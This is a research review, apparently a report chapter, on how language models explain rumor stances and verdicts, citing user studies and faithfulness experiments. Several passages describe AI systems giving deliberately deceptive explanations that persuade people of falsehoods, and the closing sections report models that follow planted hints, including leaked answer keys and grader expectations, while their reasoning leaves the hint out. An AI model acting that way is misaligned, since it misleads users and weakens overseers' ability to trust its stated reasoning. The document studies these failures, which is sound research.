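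JSDRV uses a language model to weigh the stances. The prompt contains the claim, the posts the selector kept and their stance labels. The model must first choose "True Rumor", "False Rumor", "Unverified Rumor" or "Non-Rumor", and then explain its reasoning.

In Yang and colleagues' example about the lockdown at the University of Ottawa, the model outputs "True Rumor" and gives three reasons: the thread refers to "a reputable news source (BBC)", an attack on Parliament is a plausible cause for a lockdown, and the content is consistent with the claim.

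The explanation mentions the BBC only because User 2 claimed to have seen the news there, without giving a link or saying what the BBC had reported. Someone who reads the explanation without the thread could easily think the system had found a BBC article.

The other reasons are weak too. A nearby attack makes a lockdown plausible, but it also makes a false rumor of one plausible, and replies to a claim are often consistent with it whether or not it is true. The explanation doesn't mention that two users supported the claim and nobody denied it, so it gives no sign that the stance labels affected the verdict. Running the prompt again without the labels, or with them changed, would show whether they did.

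A more useful explanation would be: "Two users support the claim. One says the BBC reported it but gives no link." This would show a fact-checker what to look up next. It would probably also lead to the verdict "unverified", because nothing in the thread confirms the lockdown.

### Summarizing the posts that influenced a model

In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) started with a trained rumor model's verdict and looked for the posts that led to it. Their model is a neural network that uses the posts' text, the thread's structure and stance information. Adding the stance information raised its macro-F1 from 0.405 to 0.434 on news events left out of its training, but even at the higher score, many of the verdicts they set out to explain were wrong.

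To find the influential posts, they used Integrated Gradients, which measures how the model's output changes as its input goes from a blank to the real text. This gives each number in a post's vector a score, and these scores add up to the post's importance. A positive sum means the post pushed the model toward its verdict. They also tried Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a post to different combinations of other posts, but this took 2,011 seconds for a thread of 15 posts, compared with half a second for Integrated Gradients.

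Another language model, BART, then summarized the most important posts. Bilal and colleagues had trained it to state the main story and then the majority opinion. To evaluate the resulting explanations for 1,233 threads, they asked GPT-3.5 which verdict, if any, each one suggested and compared its answer with the rumor model's verdict.

| Explanation | Suggests no verdict | Suggests a different verdict from the model's | Suggests the model's verdict |
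|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reply | 67.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% |
| Reply most similar to the claim | 31.0% | 43.9% | 25.1% |
| Summary of the most important half | 22.1% | 46.5% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary summary of the whole thread | 39.2% | 38.3% | 22.6% |

Summaries of important posts suggested a verdict more often than the alternatives did, but the verdict was usually not the model's. Only 40% of the summaries in the third row that suggested a verdict agreed with the model, and random guessing among true, false and unverified would agree 33% of the time. These figures are rough because GPT-3.5 often misjudged the explanations. It agreed with human annotators about which verdict an explanation suggested 68% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

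One example is a report that a soldier had died in the Ottawa shooting and that Parliament Hill was still in lockdown, which the rumor model classified as unverified. The most important reply was a hateful message about Muslims that contained no evidence about the report. Summarizing the most important quarter of the posts, BART wrote that most users thought the media was wrong about the lockdown, and GPT-3.5 classified the claim as false based on that summary. Summarizing the most important half, BART wrote that most users were skeptical and some wanted to know where the confirmation came from, and GPT-3.5 classified the claim as unverified. The rumor model and its verdict were the same both times, so the explanation's apparent conclusion depended on how many posts were summarized.

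The posts that influence a model can make a poor explanation, because the model may have reacted to features of the language that give no reason to believe or doubt the claim. Bilal and colleagues joined the posts into one text before summarizing them, so a reply such as "absolutely!" could lose its meaning.

### A debate between supporters and opponents

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Event Rumor Detection via Stance-Separated Multi-Agent Debate*, use the stances to set up a debate. Their system, S2MAD, works as follows:

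1. A language model gives each comment a reason and a score from −1 (strong opposition to the claim) to 1 (strong support). Comments that contradict common sense get 0.
2. The system picks the comments with the most strongly positive scores and those with the most strongly negative ones.
3. A model decides whether the claim only expresses a personal opinion. This determines which instructions the debaters receive.
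4. One debater reads the supporting comments and another reads the opposing ones. Each writes an opinion that ends in "Real" or "Fake".
5. For two rounds, each debater reads the other's last statement and updates its own.
6. If they still disagree, a judge reads their final statements and decides.

*Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024) split reports about a claim into two competing groups so that the majority view would not automatically dominate. S2MAD later applied a similar idea to comments. Ten objections can then get as much attention as a thousand messages of support, whether or not the objections are sound.

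The example in the S2MAD paper is a post from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, reporting that Los Angeles health officials have announced a child's death from the coronavirus. S2MAD counts comments such as "So sad." and "terrible!" as support, and "Fake news!" and "Sources?" as opposition. Under the four-label scheme, however, "So sad." would be a comment and "Sources?" a question, and neither writer takes a clear position on whether the report is true.

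The judge decides that the post is fake because there isn't enough concrete evidence for it. Missing evidence is a reason to call a claim unverified, but S2MAD doesn't have that option. The judge's explanation sensibly summarizes the doubts about the post without showing that it is fake.

Zhang and colleagues tested S2MAD on Covid-19 claims from Twitter and Weibo, using GPT-3.5 for the debaters. The table gives the accuracy of the complete system and of versions with one part changed.

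| Version | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with an ordinary prompt | 0.643 | 0.762 |
| S2MAD, complete | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Debate without separating the stances | 0.648 | 0.674 |
| No debate | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| Instructions for opinions used on every claim | 0.575 | 0.801 |
| Instructions for factual claims used on every claim | 0.703 | 0.706 |

The debate helped only when the debaters received comments with different stances. With randomly divided comments, it was hardly better than an ordinary prompt on Twitter and almost nine points worse on Weibo. This comparison is better evidence for the value of stance than any ablation of JSDRV or LLM-MIL. But the version that separates stances also uses the most strongly worded comments instead of random ones, and filters out those that seem to defy common sense. Giving each debater a mix of stances from these selected comments would show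 whether the separation matters.

The instructions for opinions have the model check whether a post may damage public trust in the government or public figures, which has nothing to do with whether the post is true. Yet using these instructions for every claim lowered performance on Weibo by less than one point, while using the instructions for factual claims lowered it by more than ten. The system may partly be predicting which posts get labeled as rumors on Weibo, and its explanations could then give political harm as a reason for calling a post fake.

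The order of speakers can also influence a debate. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 0–17% of cases when that agent spoke first, but in 24–62% when it spoke last. Those debates were not about rumors, and S2MAD's debaters answer each other's previous statements, so neither speaks last. But the judge always reads the opponent's statement last. Swapping the two statements would be an easy way to test whether this order biases the verdict.

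### Newer systems choose what the model reads

Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged rumors best with a moderate number of comments, and that its accuracy fell sharply when there were too many. Their 2025 system, SePro, therefore uses a smaller neural network to pick important comments from the whole thread. It selects direct replies separately, discarding those with fewer than five words and keeping those with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each word in the reply. This favors long replies with varied vocabulary. The length filter would discard "No it hasn't" but not "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago", although both are denials.

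A language model then works through what Zeng and colleagues call a chain of clues: the claim's writing style, its consistency with known facts, the direct replies, the wider discussion, how the claim spread, and the smaller network's prediction. It ends with a verdict and an explanation. Because the prompt includes the smaller network's prediction, the language model could adopt that verdict and pick comments that support it. Zeng and colleagues also built a version without this prediction. Comparing the two versions' explanations for the same claims could show whether the prediction influences the reasons the model gives.

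In *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026) have the language model DeepSeek-V3 read each reply together with the chain of posts between it and the claim. This lets the model recognize that "absolutely!" under a denial agrees with the denial rather than the claim. For each chain, the model estimates the probability that the original post is a rumor and briefly explains its estimate. In an example about the Germanwings crash, where the post is not a rumor, the probability falls as the chain grows longer.

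The system adds an artificial point labeled "is Rumor" to the diagram of the thread and links it to the replies whose chains score above a threshold. A graph neural network then predicts whether the original post should be linked to it too. At least 20% of the replies get a link even if none of the chains looks suspicious, so a link doesn't mean that the language model found evidence of a rumor. A reader gets many small explanations but none for the final verdict, because the network that produces it doesn't write one. The system also only separates rumors from non-rumors, so it can't show whether a rumor is true.

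### Is the crowd's stance evidence?

One objection to all these methods is that people's reactions to a rumor are not evidence about the event. The number of people who deny that the Harbor Bridge collapsed has no effect on whether it did. False rumors can also attract plenty of support. Zubiaga and colleagues cite a study of three false rumors after the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013, in which supporting tweets outnumbered those that disputed the rumors by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. In their own data, early tweets that supported an unverified rumor got by far the most retweets, while denials got the fewest.

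People can fake stances too. *The rumour spectrum* notes that individuals and bots often try to manipulate social media data to promote their agendas. In the calculation at the start of this section, five extra supporting replies would lower the probability that the rumor is false from 73% to 49%. One person with five accounts could therefore change the verdict, and the explanation would then describe the fake replies as public support.

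Dungs and colleagues argue that the words of a post can be misleading or inaccurate, but that individual mistakes matter less when a system combines many stances. This works if people make different mistakes, but not if they all copy the same false report or belong to the same coordinated campaign.

A better defense of using stance is that it can be a reason to investigate a rumor even if it doesn't cause or prove anything. Stance is also available early. In the data of Zubiaga and colleagues, the median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14. During those hours, replies may be the only material a fact-checker has.

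Stances are least informative before a rumor is resolved. In that period, the median support score was 0.156 for true rumors and 0.067 for false ones, where a positive score means that support outweighed denial. The difference was statistically significant but small, and Zubiaga and colleagues doubt that it is enough to determine veracity. Early stances can help fact-checkers decide which rumors to check first, but they are too weak to justify telling the public that a rumor is false.

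Replies can also contain leads that are more useful than their stance. A stance count would include "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago" as one denial, but the reply is also testimony from someone who may have a photo. The system's explanation should therefore identify which replies mention a source or first-hand experience, and whether anyone has checked it.

Once other evidence exists, a system can use it alongside the replies. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a debate similar to S2MAD's, but its agents argue from articles that support or refute the claim. After each round, the judge can choose one side or ask for another round. *Debating Truth* (2025) also bases its debates on evidence and allows two more verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". The judge in the Los Angeles example could have used "not enough evidence"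 to express doubt without calling the report fake.

Retrieved evidence enters Bayes' rule as another factor. Suppose the replies put the odds that the bridge rumor is false at 2.64, and the police then confirm the collapse. If such a statement is 50 times as likely when the bridge has fallen as when it hasn't, the odds drop to 2.64 / 50 = 0.053, and the probability that the rumor is false drops to 5%. Replies that only repeat the police statement should not lower this probability further, because the calculation already includes that statement.

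## Do the explanations help people judge a rumor?

No published experiment appears to have compared how people judge a rumor with and without explanations of the replies' stances. Raters have scored the quality of stance explanations, and the best models' explanations score about as well as people's. Experiments on readers' decisions have instead tested explanations of a verdict that a claim is true or false. These explanations tend to help readers when the verdict is right and can mislead them when it is wrong.

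### More persuasive, but no sounder

Yang and colleagues evaluated the explanations ChatGPT wrote for their rumor detection system, LLM-MIL. They drew ten claims at random from RumorEval2019-S and, for each claim, five explanations per type of stance. Human experts wrote explanations for the same claims and posts, and six annotators scored both sets from 1 to 5.

| Quality | ChatGPT | Human experts |
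|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |

The annotators found the two sets of explanations almost equally sound, but ChatGPT's were wordier, more informative and more persuasive. If that holds in general, it should worry fact-checkers, because explanations that are more persuasive without being better reasoned could also convince more readers when the label is wrong.

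Ten claims are too few to show that the result holds. Explanations for the same claim share a subject and a thread, so even 200 of them amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the annotators agreed or how widely the scores varied, and one generous annotator could account for part of the gap in persuasiveness. The scores also combine explanations of stance with explanations of veracity.

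It is also unclear which stance explanations the annotators saw. The average thread in this dataset has about one denial, so most claims could not have had five denials to explain. Perhaps the annotators rated fewer explanations than the description suggests. Or some explanations may have defended a stance that the post didn't take, which is possible because the prompt supplies the stance. In that case, a high persuasiveness score would be a bad sign.

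Readers may also take clear writing as a sign of reliability. In a student thesis, *The Impact of LLM-Generated Disaster Explanations on the Perceived Reliability and Clarity* (2025), 114 people rated human-written and model-written explanations of crisis tweets. The two kinds scored similarly on reliability and clarity, but people who found an explanation clearer also tended to find it more reliable, with a correlation of 0.63. Good explanations may have both qualities, but a clearly written explanation of a wrong label could also seem reliable.

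### Can a reader recover the label?

A stricter test is to hide the original text and see whether someone can work out the correct stance from the explanation alone. *FarExStance* (Zarharan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used this test on explanations in Farsi. Its dataset has 26,307 items from news sites, Twitter and Instagram. Each item pairs a claim with a text, a stance label and the sentences that a human annotator marked as evidence for the label. The labels are agree, disagree, discuss (the text reports the claim without judging it, or gives neutral information about it) and unrelated.

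The test covered only news articles, so the results may not apply to short replies. GPT-4o with four examples labeled 79.8% of the articles correctly. A new human annotator, who worked under time pressure on a tenth of the test set, scored 79.2%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 26%, less than the 30.6% it would have scored by always answering "agree".

The researchers themselves then rated 72 explanations from each model. They read each explanation in place of the article, chose the label it suggested and noted whether it left out anything important. Their overall score is (G + P + C + I) / 3. G is the macro-F1 of the suggested labels against the correct ones, and P is their macro-F1 against the model's own labels. C is the percentage of perfect explanations, and I is the percentage that broke off at the length limit but had already covered everything needed.

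| Source of the explanation | Label accuracy (%) | Overall score | Perfect explanations (%) | Free of contradictions, by automatic check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four examples | 76.8 | 87.8 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 76.7 | 84.2 | 93.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 79.8 | 79.4 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Aya 23 (8B), fine-tuned | 78.3 | 71.6 | 66.7 | 80.5 |
| New annotator | 79.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
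| Original annotators | – | 88.5 | 90.3 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o's labels improved when the prompt included examples, but its explanations got worse, so a team that picks a model by label accuracy may not get the best explanations. The new annotator scored low partly because the task was to select sentences from the article. The selection left out an important detail in 30.6% of cases.

The automatic checks ranked the explanations very differently. Claude, when given four examples, had the best overall score of any model but the worst result in the automatic search for contradictions. GPT-4o did best on another check, which requires the explanation to imply that the claim is true. This is a strange requirement for stance, since a good explanation of why an article disagrees with a claim should imply the opposite. Only 8.5% of the original annotators' explanations passed this check. The small fine-tuned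 Aya model did best on a third measure, which counts the words an explanation shares with the human evidence.

The human ranking also depends on how the explanations are scored. If only perfect explanations count, GPT-4o is well ahead of Claude, because 40% of Claude's explanations broke off early. Those explanations still earned credit in the human ranking.

A label and an explanation can both be wrong even when they fit each other. One claim was that the footballer Lionel Messi would leave Barcelona because of "structural obstacles". Claude, given no examples, labeled the article's stance "agree" and cited the club's announcement that his time there was over. The correct label was "discuss", and the printed part of the explanation doesn't mention the obstacles. A reader would have to compare the explanation closely with the claim to notice that it confirms only that Messi was leaving.

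### When the verdict is wrong

Ratings can't show whether people make better decisions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. One group received no help, and the other four received, respectively, passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both, and two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts.

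With the passages as input, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when the model's single explanation gave the right verdict and when it gave the wrong one.

| What people saw | Model right (%) | Model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
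| Explanations for both verdicts | 73 | 56 |

Overall, people who read explanations were right 74% of the time and spent one minute per claim, while people who read passages were right 73% of the time and spent two and a half minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help at all. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

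These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model must be for explanations to help more than passages. If the model is right with probability p, people who read its explanations are right with probability 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p), and people who read passages are right with probability 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p). The first is higher only if p is above about 0.70. A better model would be more likely to exceed this threshold, but its remaining mistakes could be just as convincing.

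When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation included that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A careful reader can catch this kind of mistake, but newer models probably make it less often, which would leave readers with fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

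### The verdict or the reasons?

The people who did worst in this experiment saw both a wrong verdict and wrong reasons for it, while the group without help saw neither, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

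A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the harm came from the verdict, so hiding a system's explanations while still showing its labels would remove only the smaller part of it.

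In one false headline, Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the organization would launch a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign. The tour seems relevant but is not evidence of the event. Danry and colleagues found that explanations whose reason would not prove the verdict, even if true, lowered people's belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with logically valid explanations.

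People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one.

The experiment used GPT-3, a very old model, and the researchers told it which verdict to defend and selected its better attempts. The results therefore show how harmful a wrong explanation can be, and ordinary mistakes may do less damage. But a prompt that gives a model a stance label to explain also makes it defend a wrong answer whenever that label is wrong.

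More recent models can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for it or against it. Several leading models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued against the theory than when they argued for it, although a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. These were whole conversations, which give a model more chances to persuade someone than a one-sentence reason would.

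### Showing both sides

One possible remedy is to have the model argue for both verdicts and let the reader choose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*. They want models to present different points of view, and people to evaluate the explanations as arguments and make the decision.

In an experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people explanations for both sides of a claim, instead of just one, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the model had judged wrongly. But it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims the model had judged correctly, because the model could also write a convincing case for the wrong side. For example, one claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The explanation against the claim correctly gave his rank as fifth, while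 the one in favor repeated that he was third. Someone who saw only these two explanations could not tell which was right.

If the model is 78% accurate, about 69% of people's judgments would be correct with two-sided explanations and about 76% with single explanations. Two-sided explanations would still be preferable where a wrong judgment based on a mistaken explanation does more harm than an additional error elsewhere.

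In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), Gong, Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of explanations. In their first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about Covid-19. For each claim, GPT-4o wrote one explanation based on the wording and another based on "social" cues, such as who had made the claim and where. The researchers left out the system's final verdict, but each explanation indicated whether the claim seemed true or misleading.

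| Explanation | Correct judgments (%) | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | – |
| Wording | 73.1 | 4.39 |
| Social cues | 70.6 | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1 | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6 | 4.84 |

People rated two conflicting explanations as more useful than a single one, but they judged the claims much less accurately with two than with one, and hardly better than people who saw no explanation. Ratings alone would have made conflicting explanations look like an improvement.

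The readers' 85% accuracy with agreeing explanations probably depends on the selection of claims, in which most of the agreeing explanations supported the correct answer. Agreement was no sign that the model was right in the larger pool from which the researchers selected the claims. There, GPT-4o's own verdict was right for only 44% of the claims whose explanations agreed, and for 87% of those whose explanations conflicted.

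Of these experiments, this one is the closest to how rumor detection uses stance, because a system could explain a claim's wording and the reactions to it side by side. But the social cues did not include replies, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a statement such as "three users deny this".

### Evidence within reach

In the most relevant recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict, so they could easily check it. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

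| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right (%) | Used it when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The explanations did not significantly increase people's reliance on wrong predictions, but they also didn't noticeably help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The gap between the two columns was 36.6 points with reasons for the verdict and 37.3 without an explanation. Yet people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small increase in reliance on wrong predictions.

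Access to the documents seems to have mattered more. Of the 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People without an explanation opened all the documents more often (83%) than those with one (55–57%), so some readers seem to have used the explanation in place of the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, adds that readers often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

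Si and colleagues had found that passages did not reliably protect people from a wrong explanation. When the model was wrong, people with both the passages and the explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages alone. Their experiment gave people ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, while Warren and colleagues provided two documents per claim. Warren and colleagues also let people ask for more research, so someone who distrusted an explanation but didn't know the answer could say so, while Si and colleagues made people answer true or false.

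Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess from a document's style how trustworthy it was. Several trusted documents more when they contained statistics, although false reports can contain statistics too. A precise casualty figure might similarly make a reply in a rumor thread seem more credible.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar advantage for evidence in a different task, checking AI-generated answers against a document. People worked faster with selected passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. They were also fast with a language model's explanations, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

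### Stance may be easier to check

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who also saw its explanation. People with explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. These were the best results of the four kinds of support tested.

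A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. But a reader needs an outside source to check whether Joe Torre ranks third or fifth. The experiments also used different models and participants, which could also explain the difference.

If it is the main reason, explanations of stance should be safer than explanations of verdicts, because the evidence for a reply's stance is usually the reply itself, together with the claim and the earlier posts. For example, anyone who reads User 5's post in the Ottawa thread can see within seconds that the model's reason leaves out the word "Yes", even if they know nothing about the lockdown.

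This advantage disappears when the reader sees only a summary. A fact-checker facing 2,000 replies won't compare each one with its explanation, and a warning label may read only "many users dispute this". Such a summary in effect explains a verdict, and the reader can't check it without opening the thread.

An experiment could settle much of this. One group would see a thread, a second would see the thread with stance labels, and a third would see the thread with labels and the reasons for them. Some of the labels would be wrong. Participants would judge the stance of each reply and whether the claim is true, because a reason that corrects their judgment of a reply's stance may not help them judge the claim.

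### A right verdict for a different reason

Most of these experiments on claims used crowdworkers, and professional fact-checkers may want something different from an explanation. Warren and colleagues cite research with practitioners suggesting that fact-checkers need to understand how a system reached its prediction. They also describe source credibility as critical to fact-checkers' decisions. JSDRV's explanation of the Ottawa verdict, which relied on one user's word to credit the BBC, would meet neither need.

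How convincing an explanation seems also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might impress a layperson while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. High ratings from crowdworkers therefore don't show that an explanation would satisfy a professional.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, compared the reasoning of models with that of experts. They used 84 false claims that each cite a real scientific study and misrepresent it. For every claim, they had a published expert review that explains what is wrong. The comparison worked as follows:

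1. A model read the claim and the full study, gave a verdict and explained it.
2. GPT-5 split the expert's explanation and the model's into separate lines of reasoning. Each consists of the relevant facts about the study, a premise that exposes the misuse, and the name of the fallacy, such as a hasty generalization.
3. A model's line of reasoning matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and its parts had a similar meaning.
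4. If it did not match, the researchers checked whether the study supported it and whether it was relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

GPT-5 correctly called the claims incorrect 74.6% of the time, but its reasoning matched the expert's for only 32.1% of the claims. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 73.4% and 15.5%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 they were 44.6% and 8.3%. The verdict scores are less impressive than they look because every claim was incorrect, so a program that rejected them all would score 100%.

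GPT-5 often justified a verdict acceptably with different reasoning from the expert's. Of its 158 lines of reasoning, 19.0% matched the expert's, but 81.6% were acceptable once the researchers included those that justified the verdict in another way. The second figure may be generous, because GPT-5 also split the explanations into lines of reasoning, and the three tested models judged whether these matched and were sufficient. Still, the result is a reason not to score explanations only by their similarity to one human text, since that would have classed most of GPT-5's acceptable reasoning as wrong.

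These were explanations of verdicts, but a stance label can also have more than one good explanation. For the reply "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago", one model might justify "deny" with the first three words and another with the drive across the bridge. Both reasons are correct, but the second is more useful to a fact-checker because it points to a possible witness.

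## Do the explanations show what drove the label?

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations of stance in rumor threads show what drove the label. Yang and colleagues read the explanations for one misjudged claim, but reading can only show whether an explanation fits a post, not whether it reflects what led to the label. The available evidence comes from tasks such as exam questions, medical cases and fact-checks. In these, explanations usually contain some information about how the model reached its answer but often leave out things that changed the answer.

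If an explanation is faithful, changes to the prompt, the reply or the reasoning should affect the label and the explanation in predictable ways. Researchers check this with four main tests.

### Four tests on one reply

The following protocol is an illustration with invented results. The claim is "The Harbor Bridge has just collapsed", and the reply is "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese." Given a reason-first prompt, a model answers, "The user mocks the claim by pairing it with an absurdity. Deny." Models can answer differently each time, so each version of the prompt should be run 20 times with the same settings.

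The planted cue can be an account name above the reply, such as HoaxPatrol in 20 runs and AnnaK in another 20. Suppose the model answers "deny" 19 times with HoaxPatrol and 11 times with AnnaK. The name then accounts for about eight of the 19 "deny" labels. If none of the 19 explanations mentions the name, some of them leave out a cause, but the test doesn't show which ones, because the model would probably have answered "deny" about 11 times without the HoaxPatrol name. If the label is the same under both names, the test rules out only this one cue. An explanation that mentions the name can still be wrong about everything else.

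The same test works for a verified badge. It should also include a meaningless badge, such as "spring member", to see whether a badge has an effect regardless of its meaning. Nobody can remove the model's own belief about the claim, but adding "Officials later confirmed the collapse" or "Officials later ruled out a collapse" to the prompt can push it either way. The reply mocks the claim in both cases, so its label should not change.

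One way to test an explanation is to change the words it relies on in the input. "Sure, and the tunnel is closed too" contains no absurdity and accepts the claim, so the label should become "support" and the explanation should no longer mention mockery. If the model still answers "deny", the label did not depend on the absurdity alone. A harmless edit, such as replacing "cheese" with "custard", should change neither the label nor the reason. If the model passes, the words that the explanation relies on did affect the label, but they may not have done so in the way it describes.

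Researchers can corrupt the reasoning by saving what the model wrote before the label, giving it back in altered form, and asking only for the label. The altered form could be an empty text, half of the sentence, or a false sentence such as "The user says 'Sure', which accepts the claim." If the answer is "deny" every time, the label probably did not depend on the written reasoning. If the false sentence changes the label to "support", the reasoning can influence the label. Even then, the original reasoning may have been incomplete, because the account name could have influenced what the model wrote. The test requires a prompt that asks for the reason before the label, so it would not work with the label-first prompt that Yang and colleagues used for JSDRV.

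Researchers can force a wrong label by telling the model that the mocking reply supports the claim and asking why. "The user says 'Sure', which shows agreement" would be a rationalization, while "The reply doesn't support the claim, it mocks it" would be a correct objection. If the model justifies the wrong label, it can write a convincing reason for an answer it didn't choose, so the fluency of its other explanations isn't evidence that they are faithful. But the test doesn't show that the original explanation was also a rationalization, because the model may have detected the mockery when it was free to choose the label.

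### Do explanations mention the cue?

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and argued for whichever option they had picked.

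Newer models are trained to write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which could make their explanations more faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that the reasoning of such models mentions cues much more often than that of ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more complete one.

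In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, then used two methods to check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning. The second searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models.

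| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

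A verified badge in a rumor thread is most like the professor's opinion, and for this hint the result depends almost entirely on the method. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) recommends that researchers describe the method in full with every faithfulness score they report. For a rumor system, checking whether the explanation mentions the badge is easier than checking whether it presents the badge as a reason for the label, but only the second check would show a fact-checker what went wrong.

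Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, led to only 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance produced that many switches in every condition, and none of the explanations for them mentioned a hint, excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate in the first row from 35.5% to about 50%. Repeated runs without a hint would show how often models change their answers anyway.

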